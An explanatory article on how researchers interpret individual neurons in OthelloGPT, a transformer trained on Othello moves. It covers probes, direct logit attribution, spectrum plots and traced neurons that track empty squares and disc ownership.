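# What individual neurons represent in game-playing transformers, and whether several neurons share one attribute

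## What is a neuron in a game-playing transformer, and what would it mean for it to represent something?

OthelloGPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It is a transformer, like today's large language models, and it learns the same way, by predicting the next item in a sequence, but the items are moves instead of words. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to find out whether a network given only lists of moves learns to track the board. It has since become a standard test case in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by what happens inside it.

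A game suits this work because anyone can check the facts about a position. In Othello, a short program can determine which squares are empty, which player holds each of the others, and which moves are legal, for as many positions as a researcher wants. The researcher can then guess what a single neuron, one of the smallest working parts of the network, responds to and check whether the guess is right. This is harder with a language model, because a researcher who suspects that some part of it responds to sarcasm has no exact list of sarcastic sentences to check against.

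### The rules of Othello

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over every disc caught this way. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

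In most work on OthelloGPT's neurons, a square's name is a letter for its row, from A at the top to H at the bottom, followed by a number for its column, from 0 on the left to 7 on the right. C0 is therefore the leftmost square of the third row. Othello players use the letter for the column and the number for the row, counting from 1, so their name for C0 is a3. Li and colleagues put the row first but count columns from 1, so they call the same square C1.

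Suppose black is about to play on the empty square C4. To its left, white holds C3 and C2, and black holds C1. On the diagonal running down and to the left from C4, white holds D3 and E2, and black holds F1. The move traps two white discs between C4 and C1 and two more between C4 and F1, so all four turn black. If F1 had been empty, the move would still have been legal because of the row, but D3 and E2 would have stayed white. The state of the board is hard to work out from a list of moves because one move can change discs several squares away, and the same disc can flip many times in a game.

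A board pattern is a line of squares whose states make one particular move legal. For example, on the diagonal running down and to the right from C0, C0 is a legal move if it is empty, the opponent holds D1 and the player to move holds E2. The OthelloGPT literature calls these three states empty, *theirs* and *mine*, though some papers write "blank" for empty and "yours" for theirs. Other patterns also make C0 legal, such as a longer stretch of the same diagonal with D1 and E2 theirs and F3 mine, or the row with C1 theirs and C2 mine. The attribute "C0 is legal" is therefore an OR over many patterns, and each pattern is an AND over the states of a few squares.

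### OthelloGPT

Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million computer-generated games made up of random legal moves. They represented each of the 60 playable squares (all but the four in the centre) as a token in the model's vocabulary, and gave it no rules, no board and no information about how the squares are arranged.

The random play determines what the model learns to do. If a position allows ten legal moves, each of them comes next with probability one tenth, and the best possible prediction gives a tenth to each. A brilliant move and a blunder deserve the same probability. Training rewards legality and is indifferent to good play, unlike the training of a program such as AlphaZero, which learns to win. (Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, which matters later for the question of strategy.)

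The model's top-ranked move was illegal in only 0.01% of test positions, against 93.29% for the same network before training. Memory of whole games cannot explain this result, because Li and colleagues also trained a model on data without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%. The model does slightly worse on a stricter measure, the total probability it gives to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that this total grows over the game, to 7.1% near the end. The two results are compatible because the top-ranked move can almost always be legal even when the model gives some probability to illegal moves.

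Inside, the model turns each move in the list into a vector of 512 numbers, the start of the residual stream for that move. Eight layers follow, and each adds to the stream twice:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from earlier moves in the list. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each move's vector separately. The neurons are in the MLPs, with 2,048 in each layer and 16,384 in all. Their weights make up about two thirds of the model's 25 million parameters. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for each possible next move.

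A human programmer would update the board after every move, but this arrangement rules that out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that updating the board this way would take a layer for each move. A game can last 60 moves, and the model has eight layers to work out the board at every point of the game in parallel.

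### What one neuron computes

A neuron does two things. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and turns it into a single number, its activation:

a = GELU(w_in · x + b)

Here x is the residual stream (which the layer first rescales to a standard size), w_in is the neuron's list of 512 input weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The function GELU passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. Exactly, GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The neuron then adds its output weights to the stream, scaled by the activation:

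contribution = a · w_out

A toy example shows how this arithmetic can detect a board pattern. The stream in this example has only four numbers. The first is 1 if C0 is empty and −1 if not. The second is 1 if D1 is theirs, −1 if it is mine and 0 if it is empty. The third is 1 if E2 is mine, −1 if it is theirs and 0 if it is empty. The fourth holds the evidence so far that C0 is a legal move, and it starts at 0. The neuron has input weights (2, 2, 2, 0), a bias of −4 and output weights (0, 0, 0, 1.5).

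When the whole pattern is present, the stream is (1, 1, 1, 0). The weighted sum is 6, the bias brings it down to 2, and GELU(2) is about 1.95. The neuron adds 1.95 × 1.5, or about 2.93, to the fourth number, which marks C0 as legal. If E2 is empty, the total is 4 − 4 = 0 and the neuron adds nothing. If E2 is theirs, or C0 is already occupied, the total is −2 and the activation is only about −0.05. The bias makes the neuron compute an AND, because meeting only two of the three conditions can't bring the total above zero.

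The numbers are invented, but the squares come from a real example. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes an OthelloGPT neuron that seems to respond to exactly this pattern. It is called L5N1393 because it is neuron 1393 of layer 5 (layers are also counted from 0).

Single neurons are worth studying because GELU acts on each one separately, which makes a neuron a natural candidate for representing a single attribute. The 512 coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way. Attention and the MLP read and write the stream through linear maps, which can use a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates as easily as one that lines up with a single coordinate. Training may still spread an attribute over many neurons or load several attributes onto one. Some researchers suspect that networks do this to pack in more features than they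 have dimensions (superposition), and therefore prefer sparse autoencoders, which learn new units to replace the neurons.

### Reading the board out of the residual stream

To work out what a neuron responds to, it helps to first know what information it can read from the residual stream. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe. For one square of the board, the probe has three directions in the stream, one for each state the square can be in. It takes the dot product of the stream with each direction and picks the state with the highest score. Researchers keep the model frozen while they fit the directions on positions whose true board they know, then test them on new games.

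Li and colleagues used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of the linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they got on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks with a hidden layer of their own, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes did hardly better than the linear ones, which suggests that they were detecting something the trained model had learned. The model seemed to store the board, but in a form that linear probes could not recover accurately.

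The tangle turned out to lie in the question. Nanda got there by way of L5N1393. On black's turns this neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, and on white's turns to the opposite colours. Described in terms of black and white, the neuron appears to change its meaning at every move. Described in terms of mine and theirs, it has one meaning throughout. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes on mine, theirs and empty, with these results (percentage of squares classified correctly):

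| Probe | After layer 0 | After layer 2 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The gap arises because "mine" and "theirs" swap colours every move. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is theirs, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m · t, with +1 for black. If the stream encodes m along some direction, that direction points towards black on one move and towards white on the next. A linear probe uses the same direction on every move, so over a whole game the two cases cancel. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that this is how the original nonlinear probes succeeded. The 75% is also consistent with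 this explanation. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and got nearly identical figures, from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the last. The result also does not seem to depend on one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

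Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's accuracy means little until it is compared with a floor, the score that simple facts about the input would give anyway. Nanda and colleagues report one such floor for Othello, where always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. The mine/theirs/empty probes score well above that. But even a perfect score would not show whether the model uses the information.

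To test whether the model relies on the "mine" direction for a square, Nanda and colleagues took a position with an opponent's disc on that square and added a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at each layer. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Judged by that board, the predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors across 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had already done much the same with nonlinear probes and a more laborious procedure. Their method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors), which the model could hardly have recalled from training.

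A probe can read information from a network that does not use it, or no longer uses it. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer model that picks a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe reads the board from it about as well as from the first layer of a deeper model, but editing that board representation does not steer the model's moves. In their eight-layer model, edits in the last two layers also had no effect, although the probe was close to its best there.

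Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a probe on the stream after layer 5, where it scored 99.4%. They then erased the probe's directions from the stream (two for each square are enough to separate three states) and trained a new probe on what was left. It scored 33%, which they equate with chance. Always answering "empty" would be right about half the time on ordinary positions, so their score presumably gives the three states equal weight. The large drop suggests that the stream at this depth holds only one linear copy of each square's state, but it doesn't show how many neurons help to write that copy or how many read it.

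### What "represents" can mean for a neuron

The probes concern directions in the whole residual stream. When a researcher writes that a single neuron represents an attribute, "represents" can mean any of three things, and one can be true of a neuron without the others.

Saying that a neuron represents an attribute may mean that it fires whenever the attribute holds, or that it fires only when the attribute holds. Both are claims about correlation, and both require a rule for what counts as firing, because an activation is a number. Singh and colleagues, for instance, count a neuron as on when its activation exceeds a tenth of its maximum. Suppose that among 1,000 positions a certain board pattern occurs in 40, a neuron fires in 50, and the two coincide in 36. The neuron's recall is 36/40 = 0.90, and its precision is 36/50 = 0.72. The F1 score combines them as 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72)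 = 0.80, but doesn't show which is lower. Recall alone is also inadequate, because a neuron that was always on would have perfect recall for every attribute while giving no information about the position.

Nanda compared the activations of neuron L5N1393 in positions with and without the diagonal pattern. Almost all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but the neuron's activation was below zero in many other positions with the pattern. The neuron may respond to something narrower that nobody has described yet.

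The scores also depend on which attribute one tests. Suppose a neuron fires equally for the diagonal C0, D1, E2 and the row C0, C1, C2. If we test it against the diagonal alone, it has perfect recall but mediocre precision, and it might seem to have two unrelated meanings. But both patterns are cases of "C0 is legal", and the neuron has perfect precision and incomplete recall for that attribute. The rules of the game also make some attributes correlate. A corner can be occupied only if at least one of its neighbours is, so a neuron that responds to the corner will correlate with the neighbours whether or not its computation uses them.

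The third claim is that the model uses the neuron's firing. If it does, changing only the neuron's activation should change the predicted moves as a change in the attribute would. Correlation alone cannot establish this, as the one-layer model of Hazineh and colleagues shows for directions in the stream. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) defines a precise test for language models. To test whether a neuron represents years, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt of the form "The year after Y is", replaces the neuron's activation with the one it had for a different year, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. In Othello, the experimenter would give a neuron the activation it would have on another board and check whether the model's prediction of a move's legality changes accordingly.

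A model can also use a neuron to a greater or lesser degree. OthelloGPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and Nanda notes that this encourages redundancy. If three neurons do the same job, removing one may change almost nothing, even though the model uses all three.

The remaining questions about OthelloGPT and its relatives are what single neurons represent, in each of these senses, and whether one neuron represents a given attribute or several share it. Counting suggests that there is room for sharing. The 64 squares have three states each, which makes 192 attributes, although four never occur because the centre squares are never empty. The legality of the 60 playable squares brings the total to 252, and the network has 16,384 neurons. But there are many more board patterns than squares, and neurons that seem to share the attribute "C0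 is legal" could be copies of one another or could each cover a different line through C0.

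## How do researchers find out what a single neuron responds to?

Nanda examined neuron L5N1393 with four tools. The results mostly suggest that the neuron responds to one diagonal pattern: C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine. Two of the results don't fit this reading, so the neuron is a good example of what each tool measures and how it can mislead.

Nanda first noticed neuron L5N1393 when comparing two versions of one game. The versions share their first 29 moves, but the 30th is H0 in the first and G0 in the second. C0 is legal after H0 but not after G0. When Nanda copied single activations from the first version into the second (activation patching), copying L5N1393's activation had a surprisingly large effect on the model's prediction for C0.

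### Direct logit attribution

OthelloGPT gives every move a score, its logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Direct logit attribution measures how much a neuron adds to each logit by writing to the residual stream, and leaves out any effect it has on later layers. For a move m, the calculation is:

contribution to the logit of m = a · (w_out · u_m) / s

Here a and w_out are the neuron's activation and output weights, as before, and u_m is the list of 512 weights that the model's final linear map uses for m. Just before this map, the model rescales the stream by dividing it by s.

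Only a and s vary from position to position. The dot product w_out · u_m is constant, so each neuron has a fixed profile over the 60 moves, which its activation scales up or down. The profile of L5N1393 has a large positive value for C0 and a small positive one for D1. Simple profiles seem to be common. Among the neurons with the highest average activations in each layer, Nanda saw many that appeared to connect to a single move.

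The profile describes what the neuron does when it fires, and gives only a hint about when it fires. For example, a neuron that promotes C0 is most useful if it fires when C0 is a legal move, which narrows the search for what the neuron responds to.

The method misses a neuron's effects through later layers. L5N1393 has two layers after it, and its effect in the patching experiment was much larger than its direct attribution. Large attributions can also nearly cancel each other. Between the two versions of the game, the attributions of two layer-7 neurons to C0 differed by +2.43 and −2.47, so either neuron would look decisive on its own. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a related problem in a small language model, where some components erase what earlier ones have written to the stream. The earlier component then seems to push the prediction one way and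 the later one seems to push it back, although the earlier output never reaches the end of the stream.

The rescaling causes a subtler error. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, (3, 4). The model divides them by the vector's length, 5, and the first result, 0.6, is the logit of some move. A component that wrote (0, 4) has an attribution of zero for this move, because it added nothing to the first number. But without that component the stream would be (3, 0), its length would be 3, and the logit would be 1, so the component lowers the logit by 0.4.

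*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, describes neurons in real networks that work this way. They have unusually large weights and scale down the logits through the final normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The error averaged 49% of the size of the true direct effect, and it fell to zero after they retrained the model to work with a fixed scale. The exact size of L5N1393's boost to C0 is therefore uncertain, but the neuron's profile comes directly from the weights.

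### The positions on which the neuron fires most

To see when the neuron fires, Nanda ran OthelloGPT on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and picked out the 30 moves with the highest activations. A list of moves is hard to interpret, so Nanda looked at the boards instead.

The colours on D1 and E2 differed from board to board because they depend on whose turn it is. Within a game, the neuron fired on alternate moves, on black's turns in some games and white's in others. Nanda coded black as 1, white as −1 and empty as 0, flipped the signs on every other move so that they showed whether a piece belonged to the player to move, and averaged the 30 boards. On all 30, D1 held an opponent's piece ("theirs") and E2 held a piece of the player to move ("mine").

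A few other neurons also gave a clear picture only after the flip, so Nanda suspected that the model stores the whole board as "mine" and "theirs". A quick first test was to train one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Each recovered the board almost perfectly on its own turns, and the two probes' directions were nearly negatives of each other, as expected if the model stores the board this way.

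An average over top positions doesn't distinguish a square that is always empty from one that is mine half the time and theirs the other half, because both average zero. Nanda therefore also measured how often each square was occupied.

A more serious problem is that the top positions show only what is true when the neuron fires strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that fires on pictures of pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires only on the dogs and the cat. "Animal" describes those three pictures as well as "pet" does. Ruling out "animal" requires checking the other three pictures, which show animals but don't make the neuron fire.

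Top examples measure what this report calls precision, the share of firings in which the attribute holds. Oikarinen and colleagues call this recall because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. They tested 18 measures by deleting half of the correct labels or adding wrong ones. Either change should lower a description's score. Only five measures passed both tests, including the F1 score and ordinary correlation.

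The 30 top positions for L5N1393 have the same weakness. Both "D1 is theirs" and "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" fit all 30, and the set includes no positions where either description holds but the neuron is off.

The choice of data matters too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which people interpreted the same directions in BERT, an early Google language model, very differently depending on which collection of text the top examples came from. Fifty random games are a fair sample of the games OthelloGPT was trained on, but the 30 positions are probably less varied than 30 unrelated positions would be, because when a neuron fires on alternate moves of a game, several positions can come from that game and share most of their discs.

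### Reading the input weights through a probe

A researcher can compare a neuron's input weights with the directions obtained from a probe for the state of each square, usually by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The toy neuron from the introduction had input weights (2, 2, 2, 0) for "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs", "E2 is mine" and the evidence so far that C0 is legal. Its cosine similarity is 2/√12, or about 0.58, with each of the first three directions and 0 with the last. When directions are at right angles to each other, the square of each cosine similarity is the share of the input weights that the direction explains. The first three directions therefore explain a third each, and the last explains none.

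For OthelloGPT, Nanda reduced the probe's three directions for each square to two. One is the difference between mine and theirs, and the other is the empty direction minus the average of the other two. This makes 124 directions, leaving out the empty direction for the four centre squares. The input weights of neuron L5N1393 mostly matched "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine". Nanda had noticed only the conditions on D1 and E2 in the positions where the neuron was most active, and added the condition on C0 after examining the weights.

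The probe's directions explained 64% of the neuron's input weights. If this is a share of squared length, as such figures usually are, a random direction would score about 24%, because the probe covers 124 of the stream's 512 dimensions. The neuron's weights would then match the board directions far more than chance would predict. But the 64% includes every square on the board, not just the three in the pattern, and the remaining 36% must come from something other than the states of squares as this probe defines them. Singh and colleagues later made the same comparison for every neuron and added directions for whether the last move flipped a square and whether a player had just played there.

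L5N1393 inspired the probe, but Nanda fitted the probe to true boards without using any neuron's weights. Nothing in that procedure would make the probe's directions for C0, D1 and E2 line up with this neuron's weights, so the match between them isn't circular.

Overlap between directions can also mislead researchers. If the directions for two squares have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a neuron that reads only one of them will also have a similarity of 0.5 with the other. Nanda did not force the directions to be at right angles, and warned that the analysis might count some things twice.

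Input weights also don't show the neuron's threshold, which depends on its bias. The toy neuron had a bias of −4 and fired only when all three conditions held. With a bias of −1, it would also fire when C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is empty (2 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 3), or when C0 is occupied and the other two conditions hold (−2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 1). It would no longer compute an AND, but its cosine similarities would be the same.

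Researchers can compare output weights with the probe's directions in the same way, to see what a neuron writes about the board, which can differ from what makes it fire. Singh and colleagues took the four neurons whose firing best matched "the last move flipped G2". The output weights of two of them match the direction for an opponent's piece on G2, as expected after the opponent has captured it. The other two have different effects related to G2.

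### The spectrum plot

A spectrum plot tests a description of a neuron on every position in a sample, including those where the neuron activates little or not at all. The researcher splits the positions by whether the described attribute holds and draws a histogram of the neuron's activations for each group. If the neuron represents that attribute and nothing else, the two histograms should hardly overlap.

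Researchers had already used such plots on image models, for instance to study neurons that detect curves. Making a plot requires a person or program to decide whether the attribute is present in each of thousands of inputs. For text, researchers often label a few examples by hand from each part of the activation range. In Othello, a few lines of code can label every position.

The earlier comparison of L5N1393's activations with and without the diagonal pattern was a spectrum plot. The pattern is nearly necessary for strong firing but not sufficient, since the activation was below zero in many positions with the pattern. GELU never returns less than about −0.17, so the neuron is practically off when its activation is negative. The neuron therefore has high precision and low recall as a detector of the pattern.

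A small change to the toy neuron produces the same result. Suppose the stream also holds a fifth number, which is 1 when a further condition is true and 0 otherwise, and the neuron's weight on it is −3. When the pattern is present and the further condition is false, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2 and the neuron fires. When both are true, the sum is 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 and the activation is about −0.16. The neuron never fires without the pattern, so every strong activation comes from a position with the pattern, but the neuron stays off at many other positions that have it.

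L5N1393 could have such a further condition on another square, or in the 36% of its input weights that the board directions don't explain. Nanda suggested looking for it by comparing the positions with the pattern where the neuron activates most with those where it activates least. Singh and colleagues have since automated the search for such rules, and they use this diagonal as their example of a pattern one might look up.

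Spectrum plots can mislead as well. Nanda scaled each histogram to add up to 100%, which keeps a rare pattern visible but hides how rare it is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 positions have the pattern, and the neuron fires strongly in 60 of them and in 98 of the other 9,800. Most of the strong firings, 98 of 158, would come from positions without the pattern. But the plot would show strong firing in 30% of positions with the pattern and 1% of those without it, which would make the neuron look specific to the pattern. For L5N1393, the top positions are some evidence against this error, since D1 was theirs and E2 was mine in all 30.

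Researchers can also miss a neuron's second meaning if it is rare. A few high activations in the wrong histogram look like noise, and an attribute that never occurs in the sample won't show up at all. There is also no obvious point at which a neuron stops being monosemantic, since the histograms almost always overlap a little. Nanda suggests that what matters is whether the stray activations help the model predict moves or contribute nothing on average.

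### The boost to D1

The small boost to D1 is harder to explain than the silent positions. When the neuron fires strongly, D1 holds an opponent's disc, so nobody can play there. There is no reason for a neuron that detects this diagonal to promote D1, and Nanda considered the boost flatly inconsistent with the proposed reading.

The boost may increase the model's loss too little for training to remove it. In the games Nanda looked at, the natural logarithm of a move's probability was around −2 for legal moves and around −11 for illegal ones. Adding 1 to the logit of an illegal move would raise its probability from about 0.00002 to about 0.00005, which hardly affects the model's predictions. Later layers may also lower D1's logit again, which direct logit attribution would not show in the neuron's own profile.

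A more serious possibility is that L5N1393 has another function in positions where D1 is a legal move. These positions would have to activate it more weakly, since none are in the top 30. A spectrum plot for "D1 is legal" would be a simple way to look for them.

### The neurons that seemed to encode emptiness

Agreement between tools is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw. Nanda took the layer-4 neurons whose activations varied most and compared their output weights with the probe's empty directions. Each neuron seemed dedicated to writing that one particular square was empty. The positions that most activated some layer-4 neurons supported this reading, because a particular square was usually empty in them. Nanda drafted a figure of the result before noticing that it made little sense.

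A square that someone has played on never becomes empty again, so whether a square is empty depends only on whether its move appears in the list, which a single attention layer can detect. Nanda and colleagues later confirmed that the model does this. After the first attention layer, before any neuron had acted, they could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The attention heads' output for a played move also points almost directly away from the "empty" direction for its square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. Layer-4 neurons would therefore not need to compute emptiness again.

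The probe was at fault because Nanda had trained it on the stream after layer 6, where the model has already computed much of its move prediction. Only an empty square can be a legal move, so strong evidence that C0 is legal is also strong evidence that C0 is empty. The probe had probably learned to use this evidence, which tilted its empty directions towards the output map's weights for the corresponding moves. When Nanda compared the layer-4 neurons with those weights directly, the match was even closer, with cosine similarities of around 0.8 to 0.9, so the neurons were most likely promoting legal moves.

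Suppose the output map's weights for a move have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the empty direction for that square, and 0.85 with a neuron's output weights. If the rest of the neuron's output is unrelated to the empty direction, the neuron's similarity with that direction will be 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43. This would stand out on a plot even though the neuron does not represent emptiness. Checking the top positions would not reveal the mistake either. If a neuron fires when a move is legal, the square will be empty and have occupied neighbours each time, and Nanda saw occupied neighbours around the empty squares.

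Nanda also says the overlap may belong to the model and not just to the probe. A move is legal only on an empty square, so the model could benefit from letting its signal for an empty square contribute a little to the logit for a move there. Training a probe on activations from before the model starts to predict moves would help to tell the two explanations apart, because the probe would have no predictions to use.

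The same doubt applies to part of the interpretation of L5N1393. The neuron's match with "C0 is empty" comes from the same probe, and by layer 5 the residual stream already contains some evidence about which moves are legal. The spectrum plot used true boards, so C0 really was empty in nearly all the positions where the neuron fired strongly. But the neuron could be responding to the emptiness of C0 itself, or to earlier evidence that C0 is legal and adding to it.

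## Which neurons keep track of the pieces on the board?

To follow a game, OthelloGPT has to compute which squares hold discs and who currently owns each disc. Attention in layer 0 does most of the computation for which squares are occupied. Ownership takes more computation, and neurons do a larger share of it.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) traced a few of these neurons in detail in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One team member recorded the traces in two longer notes, one on how the model identifies empty squares and one on how it distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

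### Neurons that mark the last move

The first note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, starts by measuring how far the residual stream points in the probe's "B3 is empty" direction after each move of one game. B3 is played on move 30. Even after only layer 0, the value is high for the first 29 moves and low from the 30th on.

At that depth, the stream is the sum of three parts: the embedding (the vector that stands for the move itself), the output of layer 0's attention, and the output of layer 0's neurons. From the 31st move on, the information that B3 has a disc comes from attention. On the 30th move, it comes from the embedding and the neurons instead. For a second square, B5, the signal comes mainly from the neurons.

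One neuron stands out for B3 and another for B5. L0N1442 writes strongly against "B3 is empty" when, and only when, the last move was B3, and L0N1198 does the same for B5.

The author then looked for such a neuron for every square. For each move, the candidate was the neuron that wrote most strongly against "this square is empty". It had to contribute over 100 times as much as the average neuron in the layer, and it could not make a large contribution on any other move. Exactly one neuron passed both tests for each square. The author also checked these neurons by hand in 20 games, and they fired on the right moves. Layer 0 therefore seems to have one last-move neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, or about 3% of the layer.

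The one-to-one match is partly a result of the search, which looked only at neurons' output about whether a square is empty. It would have missed neurons that fire on the same move but carry information about the discs around it, and there may well be some. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a smaller, six-layer Othello model, in which a sparse autoencoder found several layer-0 features for the same last move. One is active when the move flips the disc to its right, and another when it flips the disc diagonally above.

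It is also unclear why the model has last-move neurons. L0N1442 fires almost entirely because of the embedding of B3, which is already in the residual stream. The stream has 512 dimensions and only 60 moves to represent, so training could have pointed each move's embedding away from "this square is empty", making the neurons unnecessary. The author could not see what the model gains from them and suggested that it stores the same information twice because it has spare capacity.

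Attention carries over information about earlier moves. Each attention layer has eight heads, which read independently from earlier points in the list. Head 0.2 (head 2 of layer 0) carries over the move before last, and head 0.3 the one before that. Other heads in the layer attend to all of one player's earlier moves, and the author conjectured that they carry over the remaining ones.

### A rule about one column

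The second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows the square C4 in a game whose sixth move is A4. After layer 0, the probe gives "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability for C4. After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs". The residual stream's value along the "C4 is mine" direction is −0.07 at the start of layer 1. Attention adds 0.19 and the neurons add −0.77, so the neurons cause the shift towards "theirs".

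The largest single contribution comes from L1N421, whose output weights push B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine". These are the three squares directly below A4. To find out what makes the neuron fire, the author split its input by source, and later did the same for another game in which it stays silent:

| Source of L1N421's input | Last move A4, B4 and C4 occupied | Last move A4, B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
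| Embedding | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Neurons in layer 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Attention in layer 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total before the bias | 3.54 | 0.48 |

In the first game, most of the input from layer 0's neurons comes from L0N260, the last-move neuron for A4. The layer's neurons and the embedding together supply 2.12 of the 3.54, or about 60%, so L1N421 fires largely because the last move was A4. The embedding and the neurons contribute about equally, so one effect of the last-move neuron is to roughly double the signal. A longer embedding vector could also do that.

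The rule is a reasonable guess about captures. The opponent of the player about to move has just played A4. A4 is on the top edge, and a move there often captures discs down the column, which then become the opponent's. But the move may instead capture along the row or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged.

The author checked L1N421 in 50 test games where A4 had just been played. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 were both "theirs", and the neuron fired. In six others, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron did not fire. In the remaining seven, at least one of the two was "mine", but the neuron still fired. It was therefore right about both squares in 37 of the 44 games in which it fired, or 84%. One rule fits all 50 games: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule needs no check on D4 because it is a centre square, which always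 holds a disc.

Another neuron, L0N377, handles the check on B4. It fires when the last move was A4 and B4 does not appear earlier in the list. The steps are:

1. The embedding of A4 pushes L0N377 towards firing.
2. If B4 appears earlier in the list, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 bring a large negative signal from that point, and L0N377 stays silent. L1N421 is then free to fire.
3. If B4 is empty, no such signal arrives, and L0N377 fires. It pushes L1N421 down by more than L0N260 pushes it up, which is why the input from layer 0's neurons is negative in the second game.

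L0N377 fired in five of the six games in which L1N421 stayed silent. In the sixth, C4 was the empty square, and the author expected a similar mechanism but did not look for it. Even for B4, L0N377 explains only part of the result. Between the two games in the table, the input from layer 0's neurons fell by 1.70 and the direct input from layer 0's attention fell by 1.30. The author traced only the input from the neurons.

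At least three neurons share the update to C4 on this move in the first game. L1N421 supplies about 37% of the change. The next two neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supply about another 30% between them, and both also push several squares below A4 towards "theirs". The rest of the layer supplies the remaining third. Since A4 accounts for about 60% of L1N421's input, the path from A4 through this neuron explains about 0.60 × 0.37, or 22%, of the change. L1N421 is inactive on the other moves of the game, so the model has to get the state of C4 in some other way.

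These figures measure what the neurons write along a probe's direction. The author did not ablate L1N421, so the figures don't show how well the model would track C4 without that neuron.

### What happens when the rule is wrong

In the seven games where L1N421 misfires, later layers correct the board representation. The author counted a square as settled once the probe gave one state a probability above 80%. The squares whose true state was "mine" settled correctly after layer 1 in one game, after layer 3 in four and after layer 4 in two. In one of the two games that took until layer 4, B4 and C4 were both "mine", but the probe classified both as "theirs" after layer 2. Its results were inconclusive after layer 3 and correct after layer 4.

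Lin and colleagues saw similar wavering in many games. The probe's reading for a square often rises and falls several times between layers 0 and 4, as it would if the model were adding up many rules that are usually but not always right. But they used a probe trained on the stream after layer 6. The false "emptiness" neurons showed that such a probe can pick up other information, so some of the wavering may come from the probe.

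### Captures, and the colours that attention copies

L1N421's activation doesn't depend on the colours of the discs before the move, so it can't detect whether a capture took place. Detecting a capture requires checking for an opponent's disc at the far end of the line and my discs in between.

Neuron L1N1411 comes closer to this. Its input weights match a last move on F5, G6 or H7 together with an opponent's disc on C2. These four squares lie on one diagonal, with D3 next to C2. When the neuron fires, its output represents D3 as flipped by the last move and now held by the opponent. For example, if the current player has discs on D3 and E4 and the opponent has one on C2, the opponent flips both of the current player's discs by playing F5. Many other neurons have weights that look like capture rules, but keeping only the neurons that fit the relevant rule did not generally preserve the flips.

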